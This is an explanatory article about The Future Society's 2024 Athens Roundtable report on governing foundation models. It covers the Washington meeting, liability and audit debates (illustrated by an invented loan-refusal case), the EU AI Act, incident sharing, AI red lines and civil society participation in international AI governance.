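# The Future Society's Athens Roundtable recommendations on governing foundation models

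## The Washington meeting and the report it produced

*Towards Effective Governance of Foundation Models and Generative AI* is a 2024 policy report from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. It came out of the fifth Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a two-day conference at George Washington University in Washington, D.C., on 30 November and 1 December 2023. A one-line summary in The Future Society's staff profile of Niki Iliadis describes the report as highlights of the meeting together with "8 key recommendations that emerged from discussions", but does not list the recommendations.

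The report probably appeared in March 2024. The Future Society's site map lists the cover image under that month, and the organisation's spring newsletter used the same image. The summary names no individual author and is written in the organisation's voice ("we present"). Iliadis oversees the Roundtable as head of the group's international work, but that doesn't establish that she wrote the report.

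The Future Society operates in the United States and Europe, and its *Press Room* gives its mission as "to align AI through better governance". Besides running the Roundtable, it answers governments' requests for comment and helps them write policy. For example, it helped draft Rwanda's national AI policy, which the cabinet approved in April 2023.

### The terms in the title

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. In a briefing for the UK public sector, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, gave the examples of GPT-3 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the chatbot ChatGPT at the time. According to the glossary in the UAE Government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), foundation models typically have billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. One common way to adapt a model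 is fine-tuning, which is further training on material relevant to a particular task.

Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, sound, video or code. The category overlaps heavily with foundation models, which are defined by how many uses they can serve. A small system that only composes piano music is generative but has few other uses, so it isn't much of a foundation model.

Foundation models are awkward to regulate because they have so many uses. A regulator can test a loan-scoring tool on loan applications, but the company that trains a foundation model cannot list all its uses in advance, and often other companies put it to those uses. Policy writers therefore separate the developer, who builds the model, from the deployer, who uses it in a product or service. The distinction matters most for liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. If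 a hospital's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the fault may lie with the hospital, with the firm that trained the model, or partly with each.

### From legal software to foundation models

The Roundtable started with a narrower subject, the use of AI in law. IEEE (an engineers' association that also writes technical standards), the law firm Covington & Burling, The Future Society and ELONtech (a European observatory on law and new technology) hosted the first edition in Greece on 21 and 22 September 2019. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019), more than 80 participants debated how to make sure that legal AI tools work as intended and that their operators are competent. Law firms were buying such software to save money, and the question was whether courts and clients could trust it.

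By the Roundtable's second edition, the discussion had already widened to AI regulation in general. An attendee wrote about the meeting for the Responsible AI Institute in *AI Regulation Must be a Global Effort That's Values-driven, Risk-based, and Evidence-informed*. The attendee described a patchwork of rules, including San Francisco's ban on facial recognition and an Illinois law on AI in video interviews, and asked whether a harmonised global framework was likely.

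The fourth edition, held at the European Parliament in Brussels in December 2022, dealt with implementation and enforcement. Its programme, The Future Society's *Fourth Edition of The Athens Roundtable* (2022), promised an "action-oriented dialogue" on putting legal and compliance measures into operation. A related document, *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2023), also turned from the design of law to its enforcement and made ten recommendations. It was the second manifesto by a transatlantic group of experts, whose first was about the relationship between democratic law-making and technology.

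Then ChatGPT arrived, and the organisers changed the subject again. In the announcement for the fifth edition, the IISTP's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), the university institute that co-hosted the meeting wrote of a "seismic shift" since the last gathering. General-purpose systems had spread into consumer products within a year. A forum that had begun with software for lawyers now took up models that could end up in almost any profession's software. (The series has carried on since, reaching a seventh edition in London in December 2025.)

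### Two days at George Washington University

The organisers set the fifth edition two aims. One was to discuss a comprehensive approach to governing generative AI and foundation models, with safety assessments, security measures and regulation from development through deployment. The other was to examine how international coordination and new institutions could counter geopolitical and market pressures while upholding fundamental rights. George Washington University's *Athens Roundtable* (2023), a notice for the event, listed the worries behind these aims, which included the growing power of large technology companies, threats to "the democratic order", and regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to steer their regulator. The digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2023), another co-host, named measurement and evaluation, compliance and law enforcement among the themes.

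The meeting was well timed to influence AI rules. OpenAI had released ChatGPT exactly one year before the opening day. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the British government had held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November. Negotiators in Brussels were finishing talks on the EU's AI Act and reached political agreement on 8 December, a week after the Roundtable closed. In its press release, carried by Newswire as *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023), The Future Society called such openings "policy windows" and urged people to act on them.

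That release names eleven co-hosts. Two were research institutes at or partly run by the university, and three were intergovernmental bodies: UNESCO, the OECD and the World Bank. The others were IEEE, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the law firms Paul, Weiss and Arnold & Porter, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy. The Greek embassy lent its patronage. *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023), an article on the university's news site, GW Today, calls the same bodies "co-sponsors". Neither label distinguishes those that gave money from those that gave a room, the use of their name or staff time.

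Anyone could attend for free, in the auditorium or online. GW Today lists Senators Richard Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and Representatives Yvette Clarke and Sara Jacobs as speakers. It also mentions representatives of the Tanzanian and Czech governments, the European Union and the United Nations, along with researchers and people from industry. Google is the only company it names among the speakers.

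The press release had announced others, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill and Keith Sonderling, a commissioner at the US agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination. It also named Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, which was then days from agreement.

### What the American speakers argued

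GW Today's account focuses on the American legislators, who argued for federal regulation that would prevent the worst outcomes while leaving room for innovation. They wanted rules flexible enough to handle problems not yet identified, as well as familiar ones such as data security, fraud and election deepfakes.

Blumenthal said Congress had faced a choice about protecting privacy and restraining the power of social media companies, and it "failed to act", leaving "gigantic monopolies" with power over large parts of the economy. His argument supports legislating before an industry consolidates, but leaves open what the law should require.

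Schatz and Klobuchar came closer to saying what it should require, and they favoured different instruments. Schatz asked for "basic, common sense, future-proof principles". He had introduced legislation to label AI-generated content and to empower a federal commission to work out a regulatory structure for AI. GW Today compares the plan to the Communications Act of the 1930s, which did the same for radio and television. A commission can write detailed rules as the technology changes, without a new act of Congress each time, but nobody knows at the outset what those rules will be.

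Klobuchar was working on a much narrower proposal, a ban on using AI to generate deceptive content that influences federal elections. Such a ban is easier to explain and pass, but it doesn't cover AI in hiring or medicine.

A closely related choice is between what policy writers call horizontal regulation, which covers AI in all sectors, and vertical regulation, which covers one sector, such as health or banking. Schatz's commission leans towards the horizontal, while Klobuchar's bill is closer to the vertical because it deals with a single field.

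The lawmakers stressed that the issue was bipartisan, and Klobuchar had two Republican partners on her bill, Susan Collins and Josh Hawley. But all five members of Congress whom GW Today lists as featured speakers were Democrats. GW Today is the news service of a university that hosted the event, and its account gives considerable space to the university's own leaders, including Pamela Norris, the vice provost for research, who warned against letting the "haste to realize these gains" crowd out questions about guardrails. The account is a fair guide to what the senators wanted but covers little of what the foreign officials, companies or civil society groups argued.

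None of these proposals counts as a recommendation of the report merely because a senator made it from the stage.

### How much authority the recommendations carry

The phrases "emerged from discussions" and "we present" suggest that the organisers drew up the eight recommendations themselves after listening to the meeting. Neither phrase implies that participants voted on the recommendations, signed them or reviewed a draft.

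The 2022 manifesto on enforcement, in which The Future Society was also involved, was produced much more formally. John Cabot University (2022) names the three founders of the drafting group as Paul Nemitz, Konstantinos Karachalios and Nicolas Economou. According to the Carnegie Council (2022), which also published the manifesto, members worked on the text from June to September 2022, exchanged written redrafts, and reached a final consensus at meetings on 8 and 9 October. They then invited supporters to sign. Readers can therefore tell who agreed to the manifesto, whereas the statement that the Washington recommendations "emerged from discussions" does not establish who agreed to them. The conference was open to everyone, so it had no fixed membership that could have given its consent.

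The report does not represent the position of the OECD or UNESCO, which co-hosted the meeting, or of the senators who spoke there. The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation both needed approval from member governments, which co-hosting a conference does not require. The report binds nobody, and its authority rests on an experienced convener's judgement about what a well-informed meeting pointed towards.

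The Future Society also had its own views before the meeting. Earlier in 2023, it had responded to a US government request for comment on AI accountability by calling for third-party audits, in which someone independent of the developer checks a model or company, and a horizontal approach to general-purpose AI systems. It also wanted tools that would let people contest what an AI system does to them. In a separate response to the White House science office, it asked for security standards, frameworks for measurement and evaluation, and an industry-wide code of conduct. Measurement and evaluation were later among the themes of the Washington meeting. This isn't improper, since advocacy groups hold conferences partly to advance their priorities, but where a recommendation in the report matches one of these earlier positions, the match is weak evidence that the participants reached it independently.

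## Rules, liability and oversight

The Future Society set out its views on domestic AI law in two 2023 responses to US agencies, which are separate from the Athens report. Its summary of that report does not specify which of the eight recommendations deal with legislation, liability or audits. A later law that fits the 2023 responses therefore does not necessarily match any of the eight recommendations.

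The first response went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the agency asked the public 34 questions in April 2023 and particularly wanted to know which policies would support audits, assessments and certifications. The second response went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which sought comments for a national AI strategy in its *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

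### The 2023 proposals

The Future Society told NTIA that general-purpose AI systems (roughly what others call foundation models) need scrutiny while companies are designing and developing them. A bank or hospital that finds a flaw in a finished model can often only work around it, and every other company that builds on the model inherits the same flaw. Early scrutiny would mean that developers record what data they used and how they tested the model, and let outsiders check before release. The weakness is that nobody knows at that stage whether the model will be used to write poems or to assess loans.

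The organisation also wanted a horizontal approach to these systems. A banking regulator can inspect a bank but may have no authority over the software company that trained the bank's model, and health and transport regulators have the same problem. A horizontal law would let one authority deal with the developer directly. NTIA could not impose such a law because it is not a regulatory agency, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public Interest Comment on the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* pointed out. Sector rules would probably remain as well. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that what counts as high risk will differ by sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024).

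The recommendations also asked for "contestability tools for impacted persons". Such tools might let someone find out that an AI system was involved in a decision, learn the reasons and have a person review it. The deployer would have to provide them because it deals with the person affected. The tools can catch individual mistakes that no general test would reveal, but they achieve little if the human reviewer simply defers to the system.

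The Future Society proposed to the White House office an industry-wide code of conduct for developing general-purpose systems. Companies can adopt a code much faster than Congress can pass a law, but they can also decline to sign it. A voluntary code may still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a company was careless can consider what its industry regarded as good practice.

### Fault, strict liability and proof

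Under fault-based liability, such as negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability doesn't require the claimant to show carelessness, but the claimant still has to prove the harm and its cause and, in product cases, usually a defect too.

Under a fault rule, the victim bears the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Strict liability shifts that cost to the company, which gives it a reason to look for safety improvements beyond the accepted minimum, and perhaps to withhold a product that does more harm than good. Strict liability is harder on small developers, which may not be able to pay or to find an insurer.

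Supporters of AI liability argue that courts can apply it to new kinds of harm without waiting for a legislature to foresee them. But fault depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and even developers cannot fully predict what their models will produce.

Causation is even harder to prove. An expert can often find the line of code responsible for a conventional program's bad decision, but a foundation model's output comes from the combined effect of billions of numbers and can't be traced to a single line. The developer may have replaced the model since, the same input may not give the same output twice, and the defendants hold nearly all of the useful evidence.

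Responsibility also depends on what the developer told the deployer. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, asked in its *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023) what information "downstream" developers need about a model's capabilities and limitations, and how that information might affect liability. A specific warning helps the deployer avoid harm, but it also makes a deployer that goes ahead anyway look careless. That gives developers a reason to warn against almost everything, in terms too general to be useful. Developers may also fear that a frank account of a model's faults will be used as evidence against them.

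### A refused loan

In an invented case, Elena, a self-employed translator, asks a bank for a loan. The bank's lending tool reads applicants' bank statements and recommends a decision. It runs on a foundation model that another company trained and the bank fine-tuned on its old loan files. The tool wrongly treats Elena's irregular income as a sign of unemployment and recommends refusal, and a loan officer agrees without checking. Elena borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and pays €4,000 more in interest.

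If the law requires fault, she has a better case against the bank, which may never have tested the tool on self-employed applicants and whose officer didn't look at the file. She could still lose, because banks are generally free to refuse loans, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims where the only harm is lost money.

A fault claim against the developer is weaker. Elena has no contract with the developer, which never saw her application. She would have to show that a reasonable developer would have found the problem or warned the bank. The developer will say the bank introduced the error by fine-tuning the model on files in which its officers had turned down freelancers, while the bank will say the error was there when it bought the model. Elena cannot tell who is right without records from both.

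Under strict liability, Elena doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the outcome depends on whom the law makes liable. If the deployer is liable, she sues the bank, which can try to recover the money from the developer unless their contract rules that out. If the developer is liable, she has to show that the model was defective when the developer supplied it, which brings back the dispute about fine-tuning. A legislature could also make each liable for the full amount and let them divide it later. That would suit Elena best, but a developer might then have to pay for a use it had advised against.

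The refusal is not a defect under any version of the rule merely because it was mistaken, since even a good lending tool will turn down some people who would have repaid. Elena also has to show that the bank would have lent to her without the error. To test this, an expert could correct the reading of her income and run the application again, provided the bank kept her data and a copy of the tool as it was on the day of the refusal.

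Discrimination law offers another route if the tool disadvantages a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority. Being self-employed usually isn't enough.

A call for stronger liability would therefore leave Elena's position unclear until someone specified who pays first, whether purely financial loss counts, who must keep the records and whether a contract can shift the cost.

### Liability at the RAND and Carnegie meeting

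Three weeks before the Roundtable, from 10 to 12 November 2023, the RAND research institute and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a meeting on foundation models. *Foundation Model Convening* (Menaster, 2024) lists legal liability among the meeting's topics, along with international governance, model cybersecurity, developers' ethical norms, threat assessment and information-sharing. The proceedings give the views of people from industry, universities and think tanks, whereas speakers at the Roundtable in Washington also included members of Congress and foreign officials.

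The agendas overlapped a good deal, but the concerns behind them differed somewhat. Menaster gives chemical and biological weapons and disinformation as examples of the risks, while the Roundtable's organisers were also concerned with fundamental rights and the power of large technology companies. Liability is less effective against the largest harms. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can afford to compensate the applicant, but no developer could pay for the damage from an attack with a biological weapon. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company little reason to guard against losses far larger than everything it owns.

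Insurance is a partial answer, because an insurer can demand precautions before it agrees to cover a company. Participants at a later meeting on AI liability thought insurers could encourage companies to manage risks early, according to proceedings RAND published in 2025. They also proposed safe harbours, which protect a company from some liability if it follows specified practices. A safe harbour might protect the bank from Elena's claim if the bank had tested its tool in an approved way, but this would be fair to her only if the approved tests would have caught the problem.

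### Tests, auditors and regulators

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (March 2024) describes accountability as a chain. Documentation, disclosures and access to a system make independent evaluation possible, and the evaluation's results lead to consequences through liability or regulation.

Measurement comes first, and capabilities are easier to measure than risks. A capability test of the lending tool might check how accurately it extracts income from a bank statement. A risk test would examine how often it wrongly turns down freelancers and what happens to them afterwards. The tool could do well on the first test and still do badly on the second, because the risk depends on how the bank uses the output.

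An auditor needs both kinds of test and an agreed standard for passing them. Without a standard, the auditor can check only whether the company did its paperwork. Auditors also depend on regulators. If no authority can compel access, the company decides what the auditor sees, and if none can order changes, the company may ignore a bad audit. Regulators need auditors in turn, since few agencies employ enough people who can test a foundation model.

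The Future Society's 2023 requests for measurement frameworks and third-party audits concern the early parts of this chain. GovAI's *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, in which researchers gave their personal views, also argued for auditing foundation models. It said that policymakers lack the information they need to govern the technology, and that decisions about developing and deploying it should be accountable to the public.

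NTIA accepted much of this. According to Axios, it recommended "AI nutrition labels" that describe a system's training data and limitations, government funding for evaluations, and registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. It wanted the government "to encourage and possibly require" audits and the disclosure of information. It was more cautious about liability, where it recommended only examining how existing rules could apply.

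### Objections to audits

Cost is the most practical objection. Much of the expense of an audit is the same for companies of any size, so a rule that a large laboratory can easily afford could close a small one. Hammond (2023), in *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, argued that the government should reserve external audits and licensing for the most powerful systems. This would protect small developers and focus scarce auditors on the systems whose failure could do the most harm. But Elena's problem did not come from a powerful model. A modest one can do a lot of damage in a lending department, so a threshold based on power needs to be accompanied by separate rules for sensitive uses.

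Other critics doubted that the tests were good enough. United Nations University's *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) named models' opacity and "evaluation limitations" as obstacles to governing them. Some useful checks arguably don't require a mature science of evaluation. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it reported, or who can copy the model. Incident reports can also reveal what tests missed, but regulators can compare them only if companies agree on what to report. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention and Preparedness* (2026), which followed the Roundtable's seventh edition, still described definitions of "AI incidents" as inconsistent.

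The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made the more basic objection that audits "should not be the primary policy response to harmful AI" because they do not change the imbalance of power between big companies and the public (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2023). An audit can even make matters worse if a company chooses and pays the auditor, sets narrow questions and then advertises the result. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, expected audits to play a key role in early accountability measures but thought them insufficient on their own. That seems right, and it is a reason to judge a proposal for audits by the access and enforcement powers that come with it.

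The Center for Growth and Opportunity criticized NTIA from the opposite direction, for overlooking the market. Companies already buy audits and certifications voluntarily to win customers, and the Center argued that regulation should support this process, not undermine it. Voluntary auditing and certification work reasonably well when the customer is also the person at risk. But in the lending case, the developer's customer is the bank, and Elena did not choose the model and cannot switch to a competing one.

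### The law in December 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to address the problem of proof. The proposal would have kept the fault rule but let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. *Closing the gap* (2025), a European Student Think Tank policy brief published in May, still treated the directive as a chance to help people who were otherwise "without means to claim compensation". Without the directive, Elena would have to rely on national fault rules.

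The EU did revise its Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective products. The new version covers software, including AI systems. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. Courts can order disclosure and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It therefore makes a claim much easier for someone whose AI-controlled heater burns down the house, but it doesn't help Elena.

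The EU's AI Act is the closest match to the horizontal approach that The Future Society favoured in 2023. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But the Act does not generally require a third-party audit of every such model, so it only partly meets The Future Society's request for these audits.

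A court ruling strengthened people's ability to contest automated decisions. On 7 December 2023, six days after the Roundtable closed, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score automatically can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law, if a lender relies heavily on the score. Where the law permits such decisions, people generally have the right to human review and to contest the result. This is probably Elena's most useful protection, though she would have to show that the loan officer's approval was a formality.

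The Athens report is unlikely to have caused any of this, because the Commission proposed both liability directives more than a year before the meeting and negotiators agreed on the AI Act only a week after it.

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mandatory testing would be close to the third-party assessments that The Future Society requested in 2023 if someone independent of the developer ran the tests. The call alone does not create new legal duties for companies.

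## International coordination and the report's reception

A regulator in Nairobi or Lima has little power over a model developer in California, even if local banks and hospitals depend on that developer's model. Coordination between countries was therefore one of the themes in Washington, and IISTP's announcement of the meeting said the organisers saw a "growing need" for it. The Future Society's summary of the 2024 report does not specify which of the eight recommendations address coordination. The organisation's later publications contain more definite proposals, but these may differ from what the report recommended.

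### Sharing incident reports

One proposal is for governments to tell each other about AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. The Future Society's summary of the seventh Roundtable, *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), lists common reporting frameworks, secure information channels and early warnings among the things countries need. The organisation has since proposed an "internationally-distributed" system in which governments, multilateral bodies and leading AI companies would detect and respond to incidents together.

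Suppose a bank in Nairobi finds that an odd string of text makes its chatbot reveal other customers' account details, and banks in Toronto and Seoul use the same model. The Kenyan regulator would send a report in an agreed format to its Canadian and Korean counterparts, which would warn their own banks while the developer repaired the model. Without an agreed format, one country may record the flaw as a data breach and another as a software fault, and nobody notices the connection.

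A useful report has to describe the flaw in enough detail for others to find it, and a criminal could use the same details. Privacy law may forbid the bank from sending its chat logs abroad. Governments may also hesitate to tell a rival which of their systems are vulnerable. The Kenyan regulator still can't force a foreign developer to fix anything. Even so, sharing reports is probably the easiest kind of cooperation to start, because countries can share reports about bank chatbots without disclosing anything about military systems.

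### Testing models together

In 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The institutes are mostly government bodies that study and test advanced models. Governments were already building the network when The Future Society examined, in *Weaving a Safety Net*, how to structure it and connect it with other institutions that govern AI.

Members can exchange test methods and run the same test on the same model in several languages. If they trust each other's results, a small country doesn't need to hire a full team. But members first have to agree on what a test measures, and many institutes depend on developers to give them access voluntarily. China, which has some of the leading developers, was not a founding member.

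Politics has affected the network too. In 2025 the British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments can agree on how to measure what a model does even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Measurement and evaluation had been among the Roundtable's themes in Washington, but that doesn't mean the Roundtable influenced the choice of name.

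### Red lines

The Future Society co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines and helped present it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that governments consider unacceptable whatever its benefits. More than 70 organisations signed the call.

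Participants at the seventh Roundtable discussed several candidates for bans, including AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, AI control of critical infrastructure, and large-scale manipulation. Some bans would be much easier to agree on than others. Most states have already renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so a ban on AI help with them would extend an existing commitment. A ban on autonomous weapons would require armies to give up something they are buying now. Manipulation is hard even to define, since advertisers and political campaigns try to influence millions of people every day.

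The participants also connected red lines with incident reports. Governments can treat a run of incidents as a warning that developers are approaching a line, or as evidence for drawing a new one. This works well for fraud or cyberattacks, which are frequent. For an engineered pandemic, governments would have to act on test results and near misses, because the first full incident could be the catastrophe the line was meant to prevent.

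Any such agreement also needs a way to catch violations. This is harder for AI models than for missile silos, which inspectors can count, because a company can copy a model in hours and run it in an ordinary data centre. In a policy brief on AI-enabled weapons in Africa, George Gor of The Future Society and Kofi Yeboah of Mozilla propose using procurement and regional verification to test suppliers' claims. A government buying a weapon can refuse to pay until the supplier proves what the weapon does. This gives importing countries some leverage without a treaty, though a supplier with other customers can decline the sale.

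In 2023, United Nations University advised the UN against rushing into enforceable international rules and recommended building overlapping institutions and norms while the technology developed. The red lines campaign took nearly the opposite view and set a deadline of about 15 months, although the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate. In September 2026, more than three months before the campaign's deadline, leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing, which was still far from a binding prohibition. The university's advice was realistic about the pace of diplomacy, but harm may occur before countries reach an agreement.

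### Who has a say

Many countries have no part in these discussions. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a United Nations expert advisory body, reports that governments, companies and other groups had adopted hundreds of AI guides and frameworks, none of them truly global. It examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none.

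The Future Society helped run the official consultation for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The consultation reached 10,000 citizens and more than 200 experts. According to its final report, *Citizens and Experts Unite*, participants wanted an international scientific body on AI risks and new ways for civil society and the Global South to take part in governance. They also supported clear thresholds for oversight and a report card on companies' commitments.

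The report card would be the simplest of these to set up, because researchers could compare companies' public promises with their conduct without waiting for governments to agree. A company could ignore a bad grade, though. A scientific body would need governments to fund it and companies to give it data. It could then offer poorer countries an assessment that didn't come from a developer or a rival state.

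The sixth Roundtable, held in Paris in December 2024, contributed to the same summit. ECNL, a European group that works on civil society law, reported that more than 100 participants had come to propose objectives and deliverables. ECNL was concerned that AI without adequate safeguards can undermine human rights and democracy, citing a European election that a court had just annulled. The Future Society also asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten possible ways of governing AI. The ranking records their preferences among those ten options, but the groups might have drawn up a different list themselves.

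Despite a broad consultation on what people wanted, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's final declaration, although about 60 other countries and international organisations did.

The UN has since created forums open to all its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Civil society could attend, but how much influence it would have was not settled. Three months before the meeting, Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co-Chairs* (2026) presented recommendations from more than 30 organisations for meaningful participation.

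Several civil society coalitions wrote an account of the Dialogue afterwards. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, they asked governments to commit to building technical, institutional and human rights capacity. A country that takes part in the Dialogue but has nobody who can test a model has to rely on what others tell it. As CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* points out, the account does not include responses from governments or UN bodies, so it doesn't establish whether any accepted the requests.

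### Reception and claims of influence

The 2024 report appears to have received no independent review. The GW Today article came out on 5 December 2023, before the report, and mentions no agreed recommendations.

The reception of the later Roundtables is better documented. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites the seventh Roundtable's main report and its session report on red lines. These citations show that researchers used the material, but not that any government changed its policy because of it.

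The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) gives a participant's response. The foundation was "pleased to join" and saw several links between the meeting's theme and its own field, the study of how AI systems and people can cooperate. It had also hosted the speakers' reception at the House of Lords, so its favorable response is not independent.

The red lines campaign got much more attention from the press. The Future Society's list of press coverage includes items from the BBC, Forbes and NBC in September and October 2025. The NBC headline, "U.N. General Assembly calls for binding AI safeguards", overstates what happened, because campaigners presented the call during the Assembly but member states did not vote on it. The list goes back only to September 2025, so the absence of the 2024 report is weak evidence of how journalists received it.

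The Future Society's clearest claim of influence is that the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, from March 2024, reflected its feedback on a draft. That may well be true, but the United States led the drafting and more than 120 countries co-sponsored the text, so many others could have asked for the same changes. Stronger evidence would be a statement from the drafters, or a passage added after The Future Society, and nobody else, suggested it. The 2024 report itself is unlikely to have had much effect on the resolution, since the two probably appeared in the same month.

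Other institutions confirm that The Future Society has access to policymakers. Its Paris consultation was an official part of the summit's preparations, and the OECD and UNESCO were partners in the seventh Roundtable. The OECD's AI policy website carried a preview of that meeting, *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), with a disclaimer that the opinions were not necessarily those of the OECD or its member countries. An organisation that governments invite to run a consultation is more likely than most to be heard, but the governments still decide what to do with the results.

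### Participants' agreement or the organiser's programme

The 2024 recommendations may reflect The Future Society's programme more than any agreement among participants. The seventh Roundtable is a fairly good test of this, because the organisation published its priorities before the meeting and its conclusions afterwards.

The preview had already named "two urgent priorities", unacceptable AI risks and serious incidents, each with its own closed-door session. The summary published two months after the meeting listed three areas for cooperation: red lines, incident infrastructure, and the link between them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that the agenda grew out of research, advocacy and coalition-building that the organisation had led. Participants' discussion of red lines can improve a proposal, but because the topic was set in advance,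 it doesn't show that they would have put that proposal ahead of others, such as breaking up large technology companies.

The treatment of children supports the same conclusion. The preview listed a session on children and advanced AI, and the head of the children's rights group 5Rights was among the speakers. But child protection is not one of the three areas in the summary, although it may partly come under manipulation.

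Some participants also return from one edition to the next. The Washington press release carried by Newswire named UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Tanzanian parliamentarian Neema Lugangira, standards expert Elham Tabassi and foundation president Vilas Dhar. All four were listed as speakers in London two years later. Their return gives the series continuity, but agreement among regulars is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than agreement among newcomers would be.

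The London speakers had quite different interests. They included a policy executive from the AI developer Anthropic and the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored California's law on advanced AI. Endorsement by both would considerably strengthen a recommendation, but the summary generally attributes views to "participants" as a group, so it is unclear whether either of them supported a particular point.

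Other groups have handled this problem more carefully. The UN advisory body described its report as a "majority consensus" and added that "no member is expected to endorse every single point" (United Nations). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) named participants as authors when it published points of consensus from a meeting on foundation models. According to the Carnegie Council, the 2022 manifesto on enforcement was completed before a wider discussion planned for the fourth Roundtable, so that people there could respond to a finished document.

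The 2023 Washington meeting was more open than the 2025 London sessions and had eleven co-hosts, so the London sessions are only indirect evidence about it. Still, the 2024 report is most reasonably read as The Future Society's own programme, informed by what people said in Washington. A list of participants who endorsed the recommendations, or a note of who disagreed, would justify a stronger reading.

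### How the programme narrowed

International coordination has become a more prominent theme of the meetings since Washington, although this doesn't show which of the eight recommendations survived. The 2023 organisers also worried about the growing power of technology companies and threats to democracy, but neither is among the three areas for cooperation that came out of London. The Future Society now divides its international work between red lines, incidents, and help for governments, "primarily middle powers", that want to adopt rules for powerful AI.

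The Future Society has become less interested in new institutions. It once published an article called *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, and new institutions were still on the agenda in Washington. By the London meeting, the emphasis had moved to strengthening existing forums, at a time when "multilateralism is under strain". These forums already have members, staff and budgets, which saves years of negotiation. But the OECD, for example, generally decides by consensus, so a single member can hold up a decision.

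The focus on middle powers is a response to the same difficulty. Countries such as Canada, South Korea and Brazil can agree on rules without waiting for Washington and Beijing, and together they could ban the sale of untested models in their markets. They would have much less control over what American and Chinese developers build and use at home.
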